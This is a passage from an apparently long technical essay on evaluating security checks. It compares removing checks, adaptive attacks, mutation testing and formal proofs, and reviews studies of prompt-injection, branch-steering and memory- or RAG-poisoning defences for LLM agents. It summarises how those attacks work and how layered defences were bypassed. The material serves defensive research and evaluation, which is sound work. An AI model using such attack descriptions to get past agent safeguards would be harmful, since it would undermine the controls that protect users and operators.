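Removing a check shows whether that check caused a refusal, while attacking adaptively shows how strong the boundary is. For a fixed attack a and a check c, the effect of removing the check is s(a, D without c) − s(a, D). Strength here means how much effort the boundary withstands. Nasr and colleagues would probably dislike that definition, since they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't count one as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. But every real test has a limited budget, so a failed attack shows only that the boundary withstood that much effort.

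A system can do well on attribution and badly on strength. Suppose the document server lets staff share a private file through a link and a four-digit code. With the code check in place, the right code opens the file and a wrong code doesn't. With the check removed, both open it. All four runs come out as expected, which shows that the check is what blocks the wrong code. But there are only 10,000 codes, and if the server accepts ten guesses a second, an attacker can try all of them in under 17 minutes.

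Now suppose the private files have moved to a machine the server can't reach, and the broken path check still ignores `..`. Skilled attackers could work on the server for a month without reading any salaries. The boundary is strong, but the path check contributes nothing to it, and deleting the check would not change any result.

A single success rate is a poor measure of a defense's strength, because attackers can try again. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how the rate changes with the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Adaptive prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had had the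 same independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so some of the test cases were probably much harder than others.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Suppose a team of hired attackers spends two weeks on a server and finds no way in. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the 404 for the missing salaries file. It doesn't show which check held, if any did, or whether the attackers were competent. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of correctable errors in applying them. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) found two previously unknown kinds of such error in attacks on classifiers, affecting many popular attack programs and past evaluations. They also devised six automatic warning signs that an attack has failed because of a flaw in the attack itself.

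The remedy is to run the same attack on an undefended copy, and Narisetty and colleagues' own experiment shows why this matters. They tested Progent, a program outside the language model that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working in three simulated applications from the AgentDojo benchmark. They used the benchmark's standard attack and their own adaptive attack, which targets the part of Progent where a language model writes and updates the rules. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs.

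| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | No defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | Not run |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | Not run |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not run |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | Not run |

The second and third columns give good evidence that Progent stops the standard attack in two of the applications. In banking, the agent completed 31.9 percent of its users' tasks both with and without Progent, so the attacks didn't fail just because the agent had become less active. The Slack result is less clear, because completed tasks fell from 47.5 to 20.8 percent with Progent. The zero for Workspace under Progent isn't evidence that Progent works, since the attack failed there without any defence. The hidden instructions reached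 the model, but it didn't follow them.

The main problem is the adaptive attack, which on average did worse than the standard attack. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that adaptive attacks outperform all others. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the new wording also made the agent less likely to obey, and they concede that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The missing results for the adaptive attack on the undefended agent would have helped to settle this. A success rate of about 26 percent would mean that Progent cut the attack's success tenfold, while a rate of 3 percent would mean that Progent had almost nothing to stop. The experiment is also small and not peer-reviewed, and Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

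An undefended copy shows only that an attack works when nothing is in its way. It doesn't show that the attacker can cope with this kind of defence. For that, the tester can keep the defence and plant a known weakness in it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, worked out how to do this for image classifiers. An attack on a classifier may change an image x by at most a small distance ε, and it succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. The test then works as follows:

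1. Keep the whole classifier except its last layer.
2. Make some random variations of x that lie well within the distance ε, and others that lie exactly at ε.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart, and skip this image if it can't do so perfectly. Every variation at distance ε is now a successful attack, because it is a permitted change that alters the answer.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. If it finds no successful change, it is too weak to support any claim about the real defence.

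Zimmermann and colleagues also tried random guesses, to check that the planted weakness wasn't too easy to find. They applied the test to the evaluations of thirteen published defences, and the attacks used in eleven of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. Failing the test doesn't prove that a defence is bad, but it means the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence.

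The same idea works for the document server. Before believing a clean report from hired attackers, the owner can give them a copy whose path check lacks the final slash and see whether they find the unapproved drafts. This mutant tests the attackers instead of the test suite. The owner can also save their most promising attempts and replay them on copies that each lack one check. If an attempt now succeeds, the missing check had been stopping it.

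### Faults written by programs that never saw the checker

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used deliberate faults devised by an outsider. Its system gives an agent a task and lets a separate checker, usually a short ordinary program, decide whether the result is acceptable. The boundary separates work that the system accepts from work that it sends back. The mutants are faulty copies of the finished work, not of the checker, so each one stands in for a forbidden action. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't want the people who wrote the checkers to write the faults, because they would mostly think of ones that their checkers already catch.

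Bhardwaj and colleagues chose ten tasks and five agent programs. Each program saw a task's instructions, its description for human readers and a finished result that the checker had accepted, but it did not see the checker itself. It then had to write edits that satisfied the literal requirement but defeated its intent. No program wrote more than 21 percent of the edits. The researchers stored a hash of everything each program had seen, so that an automatic test would fail if someone later added the checker to that material.

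The five programs wrote 38 edits, which exposed 16 defects in the checkers. Some of the repairs were simple.

| Edit that the checker accepted | Repair |
|---|---|
| Delete the offending item instead of correcting it | Require at least as much content as the task started with |
| Keep a contract clause's heading but negate the obligation under it | Check that the text doesn't cancel the obligation |
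| Require a version of a software library that never existed | Compare it with a list of known releases |
| Replace the description of a code change with an unrelated one | Check that some of the original's main words remain |
| Rewrite a line that was already correct | Record the correct lines at the start and compare |

Bhardwaj and colleagues first classified four of the defects as impossible for any mechanical checker to catch, but all four turned out to be checkable. They also found an edit that wasn't a fault. One program had changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and reported that the invoice no longer matched the order. The checker correctly accepted the invoice, and if the researchers had trusted the program's label, they would have changed a checker that was already correct.

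After the repairs, the checkers accepted none of the 38 edits, which is unsurprising because the same edits had guided the repairs. The set contained no harmless edits, so it couldn't show whether the repairs had made the checkers too strict. Bhardwaj and colleagues then froze the checkers and tried a new family of mechanical edits, which keep a file's structure but remove its content. The frozen checkers accepted 21 of 67 files presumed faulty. Inspection showed that seven of the 21 weren't faulty, so the checkers had accepted 14 of 60 faulty files, or 23 percent.

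Blind authors and mechanical rules each found defects the other had missed. The best example for the blind authors is a task that requires a test for every module of a program. Bhardwaj and colleagues had excluded this task from the original mechanical edits, because those changed one file at a time and couldn't create a mismatch between two files. The blind authors' five programs found four defects in its checker. The programs had already attacked the checkers for a confidentiality agreement and a set of data-processing terms, but both repaired checkers still accepted documents with all the required headings and no text beneath them. A crude rule for deleting text exposed this at once.

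The design addresses the objection that a test's author can't imagine enough attacks. It doesn't reproduce an attacker who adapts, because the five programs couldn't study the checker. All the checkers also came from one team's own catalogue, so the counts are weak evidence about other people's checkers.

### Comparing the two at equal effort

None of these researchers compared removal and adaptive attack using the same resources. A fair experiment could restore the vulnerable versions of perhaps thirty systems whose developers have since repaired real vulnerabilities. Real vulnerabilities are preferable because faults written by supporters of either method would favour that method, and artificial faults may not resemble real ones. Some systems should have a missing or faulty check, and others a route with no check at all.

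The organisers would randomly assign teams of similar skill to remove checks, attack adaptively or divide their effort evenly between the two. Every team would get the same working hours, computing budget and access to the source code. Judges who didn't know a team's method would confirm its findings. The main result would be the number of vulnerabilities that only one method found, counted after one day, three days and ten days. The count needs repeating because a tester eventually runs out of checks to remove, while an attacker may keep finding new routes.

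The organisers should also measure how well each team's work catches later mistakes. They could repair all the systems, make a series of ordinary code changes that accidentally weaken some checks, and run any automated tests the teams had written. I expect the removal teams' tests to catch more of the weakened checks, but attackers who turned their successful attacks into tests might do nearly as well. If attackers found everything that the removal teams found at every budget, maintenance would be the only remaining argument for removal. If the mixed teams found the most, testers would need to decide how to divide their time between the two methods.

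## The view that every request should be proved to pass a check

Suppose the document server gets a preview feature that returns a small picture of a document's first page. Its developer writes code that opens the file directly, without going through the path check. Every test of the download function still passes, and deleting that function's path check still makes the right test fail. But a request for a preview of `../private/salaries.txt` returns a readable picture of the salaries.

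Advocates of formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of programs, would expect any amount of testing to miss some paths. A test tries one action along one path, but a boundary must hold on every path, including those added later. Attackers who adapt also try only the paths they think of in the time they have. A proof can cover every path at once if the system is designed to make a proof possible.

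### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed such a design to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. Tiger teams had been attacking such systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson still doubted their value as tests, because a failed attempt would not show whether the system was secure. Adding checks wherever they seem necessary doesn't help much either, because without an overall design nobody can work out which parts of an operating system need a check or whether all of them have one.

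Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that the system compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of an access matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. The hardware and software that make the comparison must meet three requirements:

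- Nobody can tamper with them.
- The system always invokes them.
- They are small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Security engineers now call the requirement in the middle complete mediation. The preview feature violates it, however good the path check is.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the system didn't always invoke the check. The operating system itself didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

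### What a proof establishes and what it assumes

Let M[s, o] be the set of actions that the matrix allows subject s (a user or program) to perform on object o. The goal is to prove that whenever s performs action a on o, a is in M[s, o]. The proof has two parts:

- **Mediation:** s performs a on o only after the monitor has answered "permit" to exactly that request, with no change to the matrix in between.
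- **Correct decisions:** the monitor answers "permit" only if a is in M[s, o].

Mediation is harder to prove, because it concerns the whole system and not just the monitor. The usual proof is by induction, showing that the property holds when the system starts and that no single step of the program can break it. A program can run in endlessly many ways, but its text contains a limited number of kinds of step, so a person or a tool can examine them all. On the document server, this proof would fail at the line that opens a file for a preview, because no "permit" comes before it. Here a proof is better than removing checks or attacking the server, because the failed proof identifies the line without anyone having to think of the attack.

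Neither part of the proof requires a permitted action to succeed, so a server that refuses everything satisfies both. The conclusion also depends on the proof's assumptions. Anderson's design assumes that the system knows who its users are, that somebody protects the machines and communication lines, and that the hardware works. It also needs a trustworthy compiler or an independent check of the compiler's output. The model has to include every way of reaching the files, and a backup program that reads the disk directly could easily be left out. Showing that the running system matches the model is a separate problem.

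A proof also depends on the assumption that the proof tool is correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes this dependence in Verus, which verifies Rust code. Verus turns the code and its specification into logical queries and sends them to a solver, z3. It accepts the code if z3 reports for each query that no counterexample exists. But z3 has had dozens of bugs that made it give wrong answers, and when it wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp also knew of three bugs in the version of Verus he used, each of which let an ordinary program prove a false statement.

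Philipp's project tries to reduce this dependence. AI agents wrote small checkers for the answers of several solvers, together with proofs that a checker never accepts a false answer. A solver's answer counts only if a checker accepts its certificate, a step-by-step record of the solver's reasoning. The result still depends on the specification, which for one kind of checker requires only that accepted answers be correct. A checker that secretly copied its input to another output, or rejected good certificates on a hidden signal, would still satisfy it. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but the wording of the theorem allows both. Only a person who reads the specification and asks what it leaves out can catch such a fault.

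### Proofs that pass emptily

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the document server denies every unauthorised request. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, takes a model of the server and its visitors along with this property:

always (unauthorised → denied)

To keep the model small, the engineer lets the simulated visitor choose only from a list of the files in the public folder. The model checker correctly reports that the property holds, because no unauthorised request ever arrives. As with the salaries test, the result would be the same without a path check.

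Such mistakes are common enough to have their own literature. Beer and colleagues, whom Hill quotes, reported that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20 percent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs. In their experience, a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Because the figure comes from one company's hardware, it can't be used to estimate how many access control proofs are empty, but it is a reason to look for them.

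Vacuity detection looks for them automatically:

1. Verify the property as usual, and continue only if it holds.
2. Choose one part of the property and replace it with whatever makes the property hardest to satisfy. For the part after the arrow this is "false", and for the part before the arrow it is "true".
3. Verify the changed property on the same model.
4. If the changed property fails, the part mattered. If it still holds, the part played no role, and the original pass was vacuous.
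5. Repeat this for the other parts.

Replacing "denied" with "false" gives the property that no unauthorised request occurs. Replacing "unauthorised" with "true" gives the property that the server denies every request. The table compares three models of the document server. In the last row, the property is the original one, but the path check has been deleted from the model.

| Verification run | Visitor requests only public files | Visitor requests any file, and the check works | Visitor requests any file, and the check refuses everything |
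|---|---|---|---|
| Original property | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| "Denied" becomes "false" | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| "Unauthorised" becomes "true" | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Path check deleted from the model | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Only the middle model deserves its pass, and all three of its altered runs fail. The model with the timid visitor still passes when "denied" is replaced with "false" or the check is deleted. Deleting the check doesn't expose the server that refuses everything, but replacing "unauthorised" does, so that replacement serves the same purpose as a permitted-use test in the four-run method.

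The last row is a one-factor mutant that the engineer verifies instead of running. Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, argues that the resemblance is general. Model checkers explain a failure with a counterexample, but most give no further information about a success. Vacuity detection provides some by repeating the verification with a mutated specification, and coverage does so with a mutated system. A part of the system is covered in this sense if changing it can make the proof fail, which is a much stricter standard than line coverage.

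Philipp applied this sense of coverage to the verified checkers. Verification rejected 396 of the 492 mutants that compiled. Many of the survivors were harmless, but the proofs had a serious gap because they soundly covered the checking and not the printed result, which is the only part a user sees. Six handwritten mutants changed what the checker printed, and all six passed verification, including one that printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate. After the agents extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict, verification rejected all six.

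### Contradictions and unused code

A proof can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function is specified to return a position strictly between two others, but the caller passes positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. The verifier still assumes the function meets its specification, and from that it proves that a list containing only 42 and 43 has 45 in it. Dafny gives no warning about this by default.

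Conflicting assumptions can be harder to notice when they are in separate functions. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, the documentation of a tool that verifies smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain), describes a rule that makes a deposit and then a transfer with the same payment attached. The deposit aborts if the payment is zero, and the transfer aborts if it isn't. No run can reach the statement the rule is meant to check, so the rule passes.

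Mutating every line of a large program and proving it again would take a long time. Tomb and Joshi get most of the information from a single proof. They label each assumption, goal and program statement, then have the solver report which labels it used. An unused goal has a vacuous proof, an unused assumption is unnecessary, and an unused program statement is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. In their binary search example, the specification requires only that the program never read beyond the end of a list, so the proof would succeed whatever answers the program returned.

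Applied to the document server, this technique would show whether the proof of confinement uses the path check. If the proof didn't use it, the check would resemble a mutant that survives every test. The technique can miss an unused check because solvers don't always find the smallest set of facts they need and may include a label unnecessarily. Tomb and Joshi say this hasn't caused trouble in practice, though they haven't measured it.

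### Seven empty tests

Philipp also tested the procedures around the proofs. A coordinating agent wrote a catalogue of deliberate defects, most of them attempts to get a passing verdict for something false. Philipp's team of agents then ran each defect through the same automatic gates used for the real work.

| Kind of defect | Number planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
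| False certificate given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Faulty translation of a program into solver queries | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Change to a specification that agents may not edit | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, which supports the case for proof. The failures were in ordinary scripts and rules that nobody had verified. All seven vacuous tests passed because no gate checked for vacuity. They included a skipped test, a test with an empty body, an assertion that is always true, and a comparison of a file with itself. The agents then added a vacuity check, which caught all seven.

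The zeros in the last column are weak evidence, as Philipp acknowledges, because the agents wrote the repairs for exactly these defects. A first repair may also be too narrow. For the change to the printed verdict, the agents froze the body of each printing function, but a reviewer from outside the project got around this with two further variants, which led to a broader repair. The vacuity check has a similar weakness because it recognises seven patterns in the text of a test and doesn't remove anything to see whether the test then fails. Philipp says that a test which runs and asserts something but never reaches the branch under attack still needs a human reviewer. The salaries request on the bare test machine would also get past the vacuity check, because it is a real request with a real assertion about the reply, and nothing in the test's text shows that the file is missing.

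### Checks that nobody wrote

Deleting checks one at a time can't reveal that a check is missing. A system with twelve checks gives twelve deletion mutants, and none of them shows that a thirteenth check is needed. The preview feature on the document server and the unguarded route in Liu's agent runtime are both examples of missing checks. One of the forgeries that Hill found by hand also exploited an obligation that the verifier never enforced, so there was no check to delete.

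A flaw in cosign, a widely used tool for checking software signatures, shows how such a gap can look like a working check. Cosign can verify attestations, which are signed statements about a piece of software, such as a record of how it was built. A user can ask for an attestation of a particular type. In the flaw, CVE-2022-35929, which Hill describes, cosign reported success if at least one attestation had a valid signature but none had the requested type. A company that required a security scan could therefore have accepted software with a signed statement about something else.

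Let t be the requested type. The user wanted cosign to establish that

∃a: type(a) = t ∧ valid(a),

meaning that some attestation a has the right type and a valid signature. In the case that went wrong, cosign behaved as if the rule were

(∃a: valid(a)) ∧ (∀a: type(a) = t → valid(a)).

Cosign checked that at least one attestation was valid and that every attestation of the requested type was valid. The second condition is automatically true when there are no attestations of that type. Hill explains that cosign applied its type filter to the wrong thing, and that whoever supplies the attestations decides whether to include any of the requested type.

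Removing the signature check from cosign would presumably let a forged attestation through, so that check would count as load-bearing, but the tester would learn nothing about the missing type. A proof would have helped only if someone had written the first formula. A proof of the second formula could succeed, and vacuity detection probably wouldn't flag it, because a reasonable model would include some inputs with attestations of the requested type. The property would hold vacuously only on the inputs that an attacker would choose.

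A simple repair for rules of this kind is to require at least one instance. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes LARA, a language for checking research claims. In LARA, a query about whether a claim is justified in every compared research record can't succeed unless someone has declared at least one comparison between records.

### Ways to find a missing check

The method that takes the least work is to write refusal tests from the requirements before looking at the code. The removal procedure starts from the existing checks, so it can miss a check that was never written. A tester who also starts from what the system must forbid will list "accept software that has no attestation of the requested type" whether or not any code enforces that prohibition. If no code does, the test fails on the intact system, and no mutant is needed. This depends on somebody having stated the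 requirement, as does a proof.

Another method changes the policy instead of the checks. In many applications, one component holds the access rules and decides, while enforcement points scattered through the code ask it for decisions and act on them. Developers usually write the enforcement points by hand and can forget one. El Kateb, ElRakaiby and colleagues, in *Access Control Enforcement Testing*, look for the gaps as follows:

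1. Analyse the program's classes and list every operation that each kind of user could perform on each protected resource.
2. Give each operation a rule that permits it, and run a test that performs it.
3. Change that one rule from "permit" to "prohibit", and run the same test again.
4. Compare the two traces, which record the methods that the program called.

If the program enforces the rule, the traces diverge at the enforcement point and the second ends in a refusal. If the traces are identical, the enforcement point is probably missing or doesn't consult the policy correctly. This reverses the removal test. The tester takes away a permission and expects a refusal, so the tester doesn't need to know where the checks are or whether they exist. For example, a preview of a public document would still appear after the policy had prohibited it, which would immediately show that the preview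 feature doesn't enforce the policy.

El Kateb and colleagues tried the second half of their method on a Java system for online meetings, with 6,077 lines of code and 87 rules. They located enforcement points for many of the operations, but they don't say how many missing checks they found, so it's hard to judge how many the method would find in other systems. The method also depends heavily on the list of operations. It would find Liu's unguarded route if the tester prohibited personal data at a destination and then tried every way of sending data there, but only if the list included ordinary arguments.

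Mutation operators that add permissions help complete the list of forbidden actions. In *Mutating DAC And MAC Security Policies*, Mouelhi, Fleurey and colleagues use a policy for one file that lets Tim read and execute it. The administrator may read, write and execute the file, control other people's permissions, and pass that power on.

| User | Read | Write | Execute | Control permissions | Control permissions and pass this power on |
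|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every rule in this policy is a permission, so deleting rules can only make the system stricter and never produces a mutant that lets Tim do too much. Adding a rule can, and Mouelhi and colleagues give the example of a mutant that lets Tim control permissions and pass that power on. Killing it requires a test in which Tim tries to do so. The matrix has four empty cells, so there are four possible additions. One of them, giving the administrator plain control, probably changes nothing because the administrator already has the stronger power. The other three each require a refusal test. Any of these tests that fails on the real system may reveal a missing check.

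Listing every entry point catches checks that exist but don't run. Philipp's project had a validator that compared solver queries with the program they came from, and it rejected every faulty translation in the catalogue. But no gate required the validator to run, and the agents ran it only because they had instructions to. The coordinating agent discovered this by searching for every place that invoked the validator, and found that the validation runs had covered only two of the three checkers. The project's main branch now rejects any change to a checker without a validation report for that exact version. Similarly, a web application can have a test that lists all its addresses and fails if any lacks an access rule.

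Under default denial, the system refuses any request that no rule permits. If a developer forgets to add a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas nobody complains about a forgotten prohibition in a system that allows everything no rule forbids. But a default in the policy has no effect on an entry point where the policy is never checked. The document server needs a single function that opens files and includes the path check, and a build rule that rejects any other code that opens files. The preview feature would then have had to use this function, and its author wouldn't have needed to know about the path check. The drawback is that a mistake in this function affects every feature that opens files. If its path check lacks the final slash, downloads and previews both expose the unapproved drafts.

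## The view that no single control should decide the outcome

Advocates of defence in depth object to protecting all of a server's files with one path check. They want several different barriers, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) holds that no single layer is sufficient for AI agents and recommends independent controls that cover each other's failures, such as safety training for the model, a sandbox for its tools and human review of irreversible actions.

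The best argument for this view is that nobody knows which of a system's checks is faulty. Suppose the path check and the file permissions each have a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would expose the salaries. Using both instead of one reduces the chance of exposure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, provided the faults are unrelated.

On this view, a check whose removal lets an attack through suggests a weakness in the design. The check is a single point of failure, because a bug in it could let the same attack through. If the mutant survives because another layer still refuses the attack, the system may be working as its designer intended.

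### Redundant checks and dead checks

Someone who holds that a control is tested only when its removal makes a test fail would suspect from the same surviving mutant that the check does nothing. The result fits both readings. If two checks each stop an attack, the attack gets through only when both are removed, so removing one changes nothing. Removing a dead check, one that never affects the outcome, also changes nothing.

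A mutant may also survive because the tests are inadequate. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a suite of twelve checks that killed only five of ten mutants specified by an outside reader. The paper lists seven ways in which the test inputs needed to vary and predicts which missing inputs explained the survivors. Adding one input for each gap killed all five without any change to the assertions, so defence in depth was not the reason they had survived.

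Redundancy also makes faults harder to notice. If the path check breaks while the file permissions still protect the salaries, nothing leaks, no test of the whole server fails and nobody repairs the check. The server then has one working layer, although its owner believes it has two. Redundant checks therefore need separate tests even more than checks with no backup do. The four-run example tested the path check separately by making the dummy file readable to the server's account.

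The two views require different tests, and a team can run both. Removing the path check should let the attack through when the other layers are disabled, but not when they are active.

### Minimal cut sets

Let R be a set of removed checks, and let f(R) = 1 if a particular attack succeeds without them and 0 if it fails. R is a cut set if f(R) = 1. A cut set is minimal if putting back any one of its checks stops the attack. One attack can have several minimal cut sets, and they can differ in size.

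Suppose the document server has three layers: a login, the path check and file permissions. When a staff member logs in, the server opens files under that person's operating-system account, so the permissions apply to that person. Without a login, it uses its own account, which can read everything. A staff member who doesn't work in payroll logs in with a valid password and requests `../private/salaries.txt`.

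| Login | Path check | File permissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Refused |
| Off | On | On | Refused |
| On | Off | On | Refused |
| On | On | Off | Refused |
| Off | On | Off | Refused |
| On | Off | Off | Salaries returned |
| Off | Off | On | Salaries returned |
| Off | Off | Off | Salaries returned |

All three single-removal mutants survive. The minimal cut sets are {path check, file permissions} and {path check, login}. The login is in the second set even though it never blocks this staff member, because the file permissions rely on it to identify the user.

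Minimal cut sets separate three cases that single removals can confuse:

- A check is load-bearing for an attack if it forms a minimal cut set by itself.
- It is redundant if it belongs only to larger minimal cut sets.
- It is dead for that attack if it belongs to none.

This assumes that removing another check never makes an attack fail. That is usually true, but a tester should watch for exceptions like Liu's approval check, because some attacks couldn't start without it.

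### Removing a layer and leaving it on alone

Removing one layer shows whether the system needs it to stop an attack, and switching off all the others shows whether it is enough by itself. In the example, the path check is sufficient but not necessary, because the file permissions and the login together protect the salaries when it breaks. The file permissions are not necessary either, and they are not sufficient because they fail without the login.

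Many evaluations instead add layers one after another, which can leave the later ones untested. *MutMem* (2026) does this for a system that protects an AI agent's long-term memory from poisoned memories. Without the defences, the system selected poisoned memories for 94 of 100 targets. The first layer, a signed label on each memory, removed all of them. A detector added next changed nothing. The final layer, meant to withhold poisoned memories, had none left to withhold, so the paper gives no estimate of how well it works. Running that layer without the labels would have provided one.

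*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) tests two families of defences separately by adding each to an undefended server. The fully defended version combines both families but also adds authentication and removes credentials, so its results can't show what the combination itself contributes.

"Switching off" a layer can also mean several things. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences against prompt injection had been evaluated by removing or isolating components, but only one report fully stated what happened to the inputs a removed component would have handled. They examined their own gateway, BARBICAN, which sends uncertain inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator. The arbitrator received 7,453 of 25,000 test prompts. Switching it off changed 674 decisions if the gateway treated those inputs as allowed, 135 if it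 left them unresolved, and 12 if it used its normal fallback for an unavailable arbitrator.

They then kept the arbitrator running but replaced its answers with a constant, a method they call substitution. When the answer was always "benign", the gateway let through 140 more attacks. When it was always "malicious", the gateway blocked 12 more attacks and no additional harmless prompts. The arbitrator's answer could affect only these 152 inputs, and all of them were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than always answering "malicious". Installing a much stronger classifier barely changed the results. The figure of 674 alone would have suggested that the arbitrator was important.

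### Nine targeted removals in STEER-Bench

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) applied targeted removals to agents that operate websites through clicks and keystrokes. Such an agent may follow a plan with branches, such as buying an item if it costs at most 50 dollars. In a branch steering attack, the attacker alters what the agent sees, perhaps by displaying a false price, so that the agent takes an approved branch at the wrong time without receiving any new instruction.

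Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites, tools and values each branch may use. Two proxies enforce these limits, one for web requests and one for tool calls under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The benchmark, STEER-Bench, has nine suites with 199 attack cells, where a cell is one task run under one configuration. The researchers ran each attack against the complete system and again after switching off only the component that its suite targets. No attack succeeded against the complete system.

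| Component switched off | Attack cells | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on field values | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on hosts and endpoints | 24 | 100% |
| Proxy for MCP tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Constraints shared by both proxies | 72 | 100% |
| Rules about the source of trusted values | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of altered site and tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from execution | 9 | 67% |
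| Expiry of permissions after a branch | 10 | 100% |
| Combination of limits across nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Five suites stay below 100 percent because another check still blocks some of their attacks after a component is removed. Judging from the percentages, this happened in 25 of the 67 cells in those suites. Zingrillo and colleagues rightly don't credit these refusals to the removed component. The refusals don't show that the component is useless either, since it might have stopped the same attacks on its own.

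In the other 174 cells, removing one component was enough to let the attack through. This is good evidence that the attacks were viable and that the components were stopping them. An advocate of defence in depth would also say that each of these cells has a single point of failure. But the researchers designed each suite to violate one particular property, so the system would probably look more redundant against attacks that break several rules at once.

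The researchers also tested the web proxy on its own. COBRA's separation of planning from execution had already blocked all 51 attacks they took from another benchmark, OS-Harm, so those runs provided no evidence about the proxy. For the 21 attacks that used unauthorised web requests, they therefore substituted an ordinary agent and told it to obey the injected instructions. All 21 succeeded without the proxy and none with it. The proxy can evidently stop these attacks when the planning layer fails.

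### Layers that share a dependency

COBRA's two proxies both enforce constraints from the same component, so they are less separate than they look. Switching off the state they share let through all 72 attacks that moved an operation from one channel to the other. A language model writes the constraints from the user's request and approved descriptions, so if it gives a branch too much permission, both proxies will enforce the same mistake.

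Hidden dependencies quickly spoil the arithmetic of defence in depth. Suppose again that the path check and file permissions each have a 1 in 100 chance of an unrelated fault, but that there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of one event that disables both, such as a bad configuration file. The chance of exposure is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about eleven times the 1 in 10,000 that the two layers seemed to promise. Making either layer more reliable would hardly help, because the shared event accounts for most of the risk.

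One layer can also depend on information from another part of the system. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that the same model refused a malicious skill every time under one agent program, while the attack got through 90 and 95 percent of the time under two others. The paper links the difference to how the programs label incoming material. This case was selected because it had the largest difference, so the gap isn't typical, but it shows that a model's refusal may not be an independent barrier.

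Layers of defense can miss the same attack even when they inspect different things. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building standards. The system draws on passages of text and on a graph of entities and relationships extracted from them. The layers filtered retrieved passages by source, checked the graph's relationships, and compared answers with the evidence they cited. None of them inspected the written descriptions attached to the graph, which carried no record of their source document, and poisoned text got past the layers through these descriptions. A legitimate amendment, used as a harmless tracer, was left off the list of approved documents, but its wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured.

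### Removing several layers at once

Removing one check at a time can't reveal a minimal cut set with two members, so the tester also needs copies that lack several checks. A factorial design tests every combination of layers switched on or off. It shows what each layer contributes alone, with one other layer, and with all the others. Three layers require eight versions, as in the document server's table.

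Each additional check doubles the number of possible combinations. Liu removed 16 checks one at a time. Those checks form 120 pairs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and running Liu's 43 cases on every combination would take about 2.8 million runs. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents acting as operators in simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers. These allow up to 1,024 combinations, although dependencies between the layers rule out some. Its safety adviser has four levels of authority, which multiplies the total by four.

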